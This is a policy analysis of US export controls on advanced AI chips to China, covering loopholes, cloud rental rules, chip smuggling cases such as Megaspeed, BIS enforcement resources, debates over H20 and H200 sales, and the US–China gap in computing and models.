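In June 2026, though, The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reported that officials thought Chinese companies had been legally buying servers with Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries abroad. Confusion about the rules dated from May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere. Some sellers could take that to mean all licence requirements outside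 China had lapsed.

BIS (2026) rejected this reading in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. The requirement for Chinese-owned buyers predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not affect the requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* agrees that the requirement had been in force throughout. BIS has the stronger argument on the text, and there was no legal gap. But the requirement cannot have deterred many people when the government's own officials believed it had many gaps. Under the guidance, genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules could keep using chips they already had.

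For goods other than AI chips, ownership matters less. A subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could traditionally buy what its parent could not, unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. BIS ended this for majority-owned affiliates in September 2025, then suspended the change as part of that autumn's trade truce with Beijing. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it. The suspended rule is the measure since 2022 most directly relevant to Turpin's complaint about front companies.

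### Renting chips

A Chinese company can rent time on processors in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and for years this was mostly lawful. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out computing power ships none of these to its customer. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close this gap, by 369 votes to 22.

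BIS acted first, with a rule of 19 November 2026 that controls what the chips are used for but does not restrict renting itself. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying one with American headquarters and the exporter reports the sale. The 2023 rule did not require such licences for any of these five countries.

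Much will depend on how BIS interprets "significant". The rule also leaves the seller to find out who a data centre's customers are, and those can change after the chips arrive. Exporters have had the same trouble with front companies, and a rental customer is if anything easier to disguise than a buyer, because nothing has to be shipped to it.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Estimates of how many chips reach China illegally vary widely. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand for 2024, with a median of 140,000. Investigators have documented far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, used customs and corporate data to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland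 China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, inside larger contracts and through companies without credentials. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that these institutions paid, the 50 shipments would have contained about 440 chips.

Trade records miss the shipments that smugglers hide, so the true number is certainly higher, but nobody has shown by how much. The documented cases are better evidence of how smuggling works than of its scale. Many of the research buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, and Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that some were already on American blacklists. In a larger case, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a Texas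 company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company.

The Megaspeed case may turn out to be much bigger. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres with Nvidia chips, and US officials suspect it of diverting some of them to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in late 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department, which is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that date, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

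Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement that it still stands by, it said that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has said that the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The case became a scandal this autumn when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an intimate relationship with a Megaspeed executive. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, calls the six Megaspeed affiliates, while Rhodium Group describes them only as Southeast Asian entities.

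A listing requires only suspicion, and no court has found that Megaspeed broke the law. The $787 million of imports shows that a customer can still get a manufacturer's chips elsewhere after the manufacturer cuts it off, but not that the chips went to China. Importing them into Southeast Asia was generally legal at the time, and so was renting them to Chinese customers. A Singapore company with a Chinese ultimate parent, however, would have needed a licence for every advanced chip. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect the firm to past Chinese state investment, though past investment is much less than control by a parent company.

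### What BIS has to work with

A BIS official conceded in a speech that "we don't have the resources to monitor every export", and that opening one investigation means not opening another. Congress gave BIS about $141 million for the 2022 fiscal year and about $191 million for each of the next three. For 2026 the Trump administration asked for roughly $300 million and Congress provided about $235 million. That is two-thirds more than in 2022, but it has to pay for controls on every sensitive civilian export to every country, including the many new controls on Russia. Megaspeed's disputed imports were worth more than three times BIS's 2026 budget.

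The bureau has 500 to 600 employees and only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, where much of the suspected smuggling takes place.

Turpin did not ask for more money or staff for BIS in either of his 2023 statements. In his testimony he asked for closer coordination between agencies, and in the Hoover Institution interview he called the bureau's task "difficult and daunting" without saying what it would need. The omission is surprising because almost everything he wants would give BIS more to enforce. Researchers at CSIS did call for a bigger enforcement budget in late 2022, mainly for better data systems, and Raimondo complained in her December 2023 speech that her export controllers had a budget of about the price of a few fighter jets. The Institute for Progress wanted BIS to track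 chips after export and wanted a White House team to watch for new threats.

More officers would help Commerce find shell companies and relabelled crates, but they would have done nothing about the A800, which was legal, and possibly not much about Megaspeed. According to reports that Rhodium Group recounts, Commerce paused its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and held up the listing for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it. If those reports are right, BIS had already identified a suspect and chose to wait. Although Congress funds BIS to write export controls, the bureau's press release (BIS 2026) says the remote-access rule, the most important export control of this administration, was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

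## What do critics of the controls answer, and what does the evidence show?

The remote-access rule tightened the controls in November 2026, but the same administration licenses sales to China of the H200, a chip that the 2023 rule blocked. Critics of denying China chips think the looser policy is wiser. They argue that the controls push China to build its own chips, cost American companies research money and give up leverage. They also argue that the controls fail without allies, or do harm when they go beyond a narrow military purpose.

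### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of this objection. In 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that the controls "gave Chinese companies the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, and called them a failure, according to Jawbreaker's news podcast *Nvidia CEO Declares US Chip Controls on China a Misfire*. The argument is most plausible for chipmaking tools, because a Chinese factory that loses access to American machines has to order from local toolmakers, and its engineers help find faults in the new machines.

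Turpin answered in 2023 that Beijing had set out to end its dependence years before the October 2022 rule. Feith (2026), an ally of his on this question, told the Senate Banking Committee that China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones, none of which faced comparable American controls. These examples show that Chinese industries can succeed without pressure from export controls, but they do not rule out that such pressure speeds their development.

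The first test came on 29 August 2023, when Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, weeks after Turpin had recorded his interview and before the Hoover Institution released it. CSIS explains that the phone marked Huawei's return to a 5G business that American controls had largely closed to it. Huawei designed the processor, and SMIC manufactured it with a 7-nanometre process, well beyond the 14-nanometre threshold that Turpin had described.

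The phone embarrassed Washington, but it is weak evidence for Huang's claim. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the rule. TSMC had been mass-producing chips of that class since 2018. In March 2023, five months after the rule, Beijing reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new state programme. That is better evidence, because the programme looks like a response to the rule.

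Chinese toolmakers have improved since then. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Khalid, 2026) cites an analysis that found the sector had reached a maturity that would have seemed implausible a few years earlier. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report with a similar finding.

China's output of advanced chips is still small. SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei, so Huawei's production is a rough guide to what SMIC can do. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 processors in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. That is 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the American figure. The estimate comes from a think tank that favours the controls, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change this conclusion. Huang is probably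 right that the controls made China try harder, at least in chipmaking tools, but so far the extra effort has not made up for the machines that China cannot buy.

### Do lost sales starve American research?

Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so losing Chinese customers could leave them with less to spend on the next design. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) made this case just before BIS revised its rule that October. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* adds that lost market share is often permanent because customers build or find alternatives.

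Daly and Turpin replied in their chapter that the cost to China would dwarf the roughly $400 million in Nvidia sales that the controls affected. The figure is much too low. It was what Nvidia expected to sell in a single quarter, as Fortune (2023) reported, so the annual equivalent was $1.6 billion. The sums have since grown enormously:

- By early 2025, Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s worth more than $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress.
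- When Washington blocked the H20 that April, Nvidia put the cost to itself at $5.5 billion, and AMD expected a charge of about $800 million for its own chips, MarketBeat reported.
- Later in 2025, Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion that year for Nvidia and expected it to grow by half annually, according to Sinocism, a newsletter on China.

Huang gave his figure while arguing to be allowed to sell China a better chip, so it is probably too high. Even half of it would be about 15 times the annual figure that Daly and Turpin's number implies. Their comparison also doesn't answer ITIF's point, because a large cost to China doesn't fund research in California.

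Their conclusion has nevertheless held up for Nvidia. Its accounts show that research spending rose from about $7.3 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later. Demand outside China has exceeded supply, so Nvidia can usually find other buyers for chips it cannot sell there. Americans for Responsible Innovation's July 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary added that H20s use many of the same components and packaging plants as Nvidia's best chips, which were then sold out for months. The letter concluded that more chips for China meant fewer for Americans. CSIS's *Export Controls* records the same concern about the H200. This reply would be much weaker if demand for AI chips fell.

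It also does little for the toolmakers. Applied Materials and Lam Research each earned more than a third of their fiscal 2024 revenue in China, much of it from legacy factories, and no other country could quickly replace those orders. The exclusionary policy Daly and Turpin recommend would hurt these companies far more than the AI chip rules have hurt Nvidia.

### Is it better to keep China dependent?

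Some critics argue that the United States has leverage over China as long as China relies on American chips. CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) argued three months after the first rule that cutting China off would give up long-term influence over its AI industry. Nvidia makes a commercial version of the argument, saying that developers everywhere should build on American hardware and software. It said the H20 controls "only stifled U.S. economic and technology leadership", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress*. In November 2026 Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, defended chip sales to China on national security grounds, according to Bolt's *Keeping NVIDIA Chips Out of China Could Be a Gift to Beijing* (2026).

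This argument is economically sound, because chip designers improve by selling chips and hearing from customers, and Nvidia's sales in China take orders away from Huawei.

Turpin accepts part of the premise. He thinks each side in a cold war tries to keep the other dependent, so Chinese dependence would be worth having if China allowed it to continue. He doubts it will, because Beijing follows the same logic and is working to escape. Two of his allies, Matt Pottinger and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden White House adviser on AI, expect China to import American chips only until it can make its own, and then to outproduce everyone else.

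Huang's arguments also conflict. He has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, but if that were true, China could do without Nvidia whenever it liked, and selling it chips would bring little leverage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, disputes Huang's claim in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

### The H20 and the H200

The second Trump administration has both blocked and allowed chip sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. In July it reversed that decision. Huang announced that the government had promised licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of negotiations over Chinese rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). The government then took a 15 percent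 share of the revenue, as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* recounts.

Lutnick also gave a strategic reason, telling CNBC that the United States should sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and told technology companies to halt H20 orders, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 3DTested, though Beijing may have wanted to halt them anyway.

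In December 2025 President Trump went further and approved exports of the H200 to China, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power by the measure BIS uses. Tom's Hardware reports that each chip must pass through the United States for inspection, and the government collects a 25 percent import duty. On 13 January 2026 BIS wrote the decision into its rules and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

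An opinion article in The New York Times attacked the decision that December (Hoover Institution, 2025). Hoover's daily bulletin, *Doubling Down on a China AI Chips Policy* (2025), credits the article to Pottinger and Buchanan. Turpin neither wrote it nor signed the July letter. His 2023 argument implies that he would oppose selling either chip, but that is an inference.

Beijing was slow to allow purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. It blocked imports in January 2026, according to The AI Policy Podcast's *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China* (2026), and later approved some, according to Reuters and Wall Street Journal reports summarised by PC Gamer. Feith testified that China had received none by April. He suggested that some officials wanted to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips, while others were waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or already getting better ones by smuggling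 and renting. In July the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours strict controls, described limited sales and noted that a BIS official, Kessler, had not ruled out more (FDD (2026)). BIS has not withdrawn the policy since. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group described cancelling H200 licences as one step in a possible stricter policy.

The episode counts against the dependence argument, because Washington can offer chips but cannot make Beijing accept them. Alibaba and Tencent reportedly lobbied their government for H200s, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Chinese developers consistently name the shortage of AI chips as their main constraint. But Beijing has signalled that it will make Chinese companies keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill the remaining gaps. Nvidia would then take few orders from Huawei while still adding to China's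 computing power. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026 that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that sales would hold back China's own industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*.

Beijing's refusal of the H20 in 2025 does not show what it would have done if the controls had never existed, because Washington had by then spent almost three years showing that it might cut off supplies at any moment. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* takes roughly this view, arguing that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance and that the administration could not restore the earlier conditions. A critic can therefore argue that keeping China dependent was a good policy until 2022, but it is hard to see how anyone could restore that dependence now.

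### Allies and military purposes

In *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023), Emily Kilcrease, a trade and security specialist at CNAS, criticized Washington for imposing the controls without any other country's support, though she did not object to controls as such. She wanted Washington to seek that support first for the technologies where foreign suppliers could most easily take over American companies' orders.

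Seven months later, Turpin replied that the Biden administration had been fairly successful at getting the other producers to join in. Japan and the Netherlands did adopt their own controls in 2023. In the clearest success, American officials have worked with the Dutch since 2019 to keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. Feith credits this with helping to keep Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips in large numbers.

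For other tools, Feith's testimony supports Kilcrease. He told senators that China still buys enormous volumes of equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, who undercut American firms, and that American companies also sell through loopholes such as exporting from offshore. He agrees with Kilcrease about the danger but mainly disagrees about the remedy. Feith supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would press the allies to match American controls and, if they refused, extend those controls to foreign machines that rely on American technology. That might close the gap, but it would use up allied goodwill that Washington needs for other requests.

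Other critics think the controls cover too much. In September 2022, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* warned that limiting sales of older equipment would harm American firms without much reducing Chinese companies' ability to innovate, and recommended advancing the technology instead. American Security Project's *AI ARMS RACE 02* calls for a return to "targeted and precise" controls against clear military threats, and considers H200 sales a fair trade provided they do not help China's armed forces.

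That proviso is hard to meet because a control limited to military use would have to depend on who the buyer is, and front companies can hide that. The signatories of the July 2025 letter go further and say that the Chinese system has no line between civilian and military uses. That is an overstatement, since most Chinese AI chips surely serve ordinary customers. The case for narrow controls is stronger for older tools, which China can increasingly make for itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that American policy has yet to settle what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure their success, and without that nobody can say which controls go too far.

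### A small gap in models and a large one in computing

In August 2023 Turpin told the Hoover Institution that the United States would probably stop China from catching up in the most advanced chips, "at least in the near to medium term". More than three years later, he is right about the chips. By Feith's figures, Nvidia's best AI processors are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the gap could reach 17 times in 2027. Huawei's newest chip in mid-2026, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The Mate 60 Pro's 7-nanometre chip does not contradict the forecast, because Turpin's interviewer had just put 7-nanometre chips among the older types that China might come to dominate.

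Chinese chips are useful even though they haven't caught up. TechNode reported in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model (*DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Weaker chips are better suited to answering users than to training models, because a company can spread separate requests across many processors that barely need to communicate.

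China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download Kimi, whereas closed models stay on their owners' servers. A month earlier, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

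| What the estimate compares | American lead |
|---|---|
| AI computing capacity produced in 2026, United States and Huawei (Institute for Progress) | 43 to 111 times |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger (Epoch AI) | about 14 times |
| Computing installed in the United States and all computing available to Chinese firms, 2027, if Washington makes deals with Beijing (Rhodium Group) | 7 times |
| Best public closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | about 3 months |

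The lead in total computing is much smaller than the lead in production, partly because Chinese companies use not only Huawei chips but also Nvidia chips that they bought lawfully, smuggled or rented abroad. Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing.

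A sevenfold lead in computing power can still produce only a short lead in models. Training one model takes only part of a country's computing power, and the rest is used to serve customers, run experiments and train other models. A Chinese company can concentrate its computing power on a single project. Because it is following others, it also knows which methods worked and can skip many failed experiments. Some laboratories also use distillation, in which they put huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and train their own on the answers.

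Better training methods also reduce the computing needed to match an existing model, but they cannot explain a three-month gap by themselves. If the requirement falls by two-thirds every year, it falls by only about a quarter in three months, which is little help to a laboratory with a seventh of the leader's computing. Concentration, copying and foreign chips have to account for the rest. Raschka's figure also leaves out any stronger models that American companies have not released, so the real gap may be wider.

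Critics of the controls conclude from the three months that denial has failed at what matters, since users and armies need good models, however many chips went into them. Supporters conclude that China keeps up by using American computing and the answers of American models, and that Washington can stop much of this. Rhodium Group estimates that strict denial would double the computing gap from 6 times to 12 times in 2027.

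The two camps also disagree about how much a lead in computing will matter. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect AI to take over more of the work of building its successors, which could let the country with more computing quickly extend its lead. Huang regards this as another step in the normal development of AI. If he is right, a lead of a few months will stay that size.

Some of the best evidence for the supporters' case comes from Moonshot. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. So although Moonshot's model shows how small the gap is, the company depends on American chips to keep it small. The November rule restricts that access,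 so Moonshot's next few releases should show whether the company was right.
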